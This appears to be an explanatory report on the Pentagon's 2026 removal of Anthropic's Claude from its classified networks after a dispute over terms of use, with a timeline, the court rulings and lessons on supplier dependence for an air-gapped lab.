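Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models the Pentagon had approved for its classified networks. Under a 2024 agreement, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran the secure platforms and cloud services that hosted it (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Claude's uses included sorting and analysing intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir operates.

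Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out some uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department said it must be able to use software for "all lawful purposes". In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
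|---|---|
| Late February | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 1 May | The department signs agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks |
| June | It tests OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements |
| End of August | The original deadline for removing Claude passes |
| 10 September | An official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 25 September | An appeals court sides with the department |
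| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Netzwoche's *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026) reports that a federal court suspended the designation and found it unlawful. But the department had used two laws, and Anthropic had to contest them in separate courts. In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The legal uncertainty may have given some offices a reason to wait before replacing a tool they relied on.

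The search for alternatives was under way by April, when generals were suddenly calling small defence AI companies, according to Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). By June the department was testing models from much larger companies, Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, Michael also said Maven users preferred the new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and he gave no test results.

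The department missed its August deadline because Claude was built into several systems, according to the BBC (cited in 정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). Whether it met the later October target is less certain. *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (hronika.info, 2026) reports that the BBC's sources, including former military staff and contractors, said Claude was still in active use the week before the 5 October report. That week began on 28 September, so the department either finished just in time or was a few days late.

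The change took a little over seven months. The department kept its networks, its computers and Palantir's platform, and mainly had to replace the model. Because a new model can respond differently to the same instructions, staff would have had to recheck each task and adjust any software that expected answers in a certain form.

Claude apparently kept working throughout the dispute, which is the most encouraging part for an air-gapped lab. Palantir and AWS ran the systems that hosted it, so the department could keep using the model while it arranged a replacement. A lab could also get through a dispute with a supplier if it had local copies of its software and staff who knew how to run them. It would be in a weaker position if the supplier also operated the cluster.

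The comparison has limits, because the Pentagon chose to remove Anthropic. It could keep using Claude past its own deadline, whereas a lab that loses a supplier unexpectedly might not get any extra time. Several companies also sell products roughly similar to Claude, but a lab couldn't replace Nvidia's driver with AMD's, because AMD's driver doesn't work with Nvidia's chips.

Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company supplied it. By the time of the dispute, Claude was already part of many systems, and the department had to find, approve and install alternatives all at once. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude, while an SL5 lab would have six months to replace every outside service it uses.
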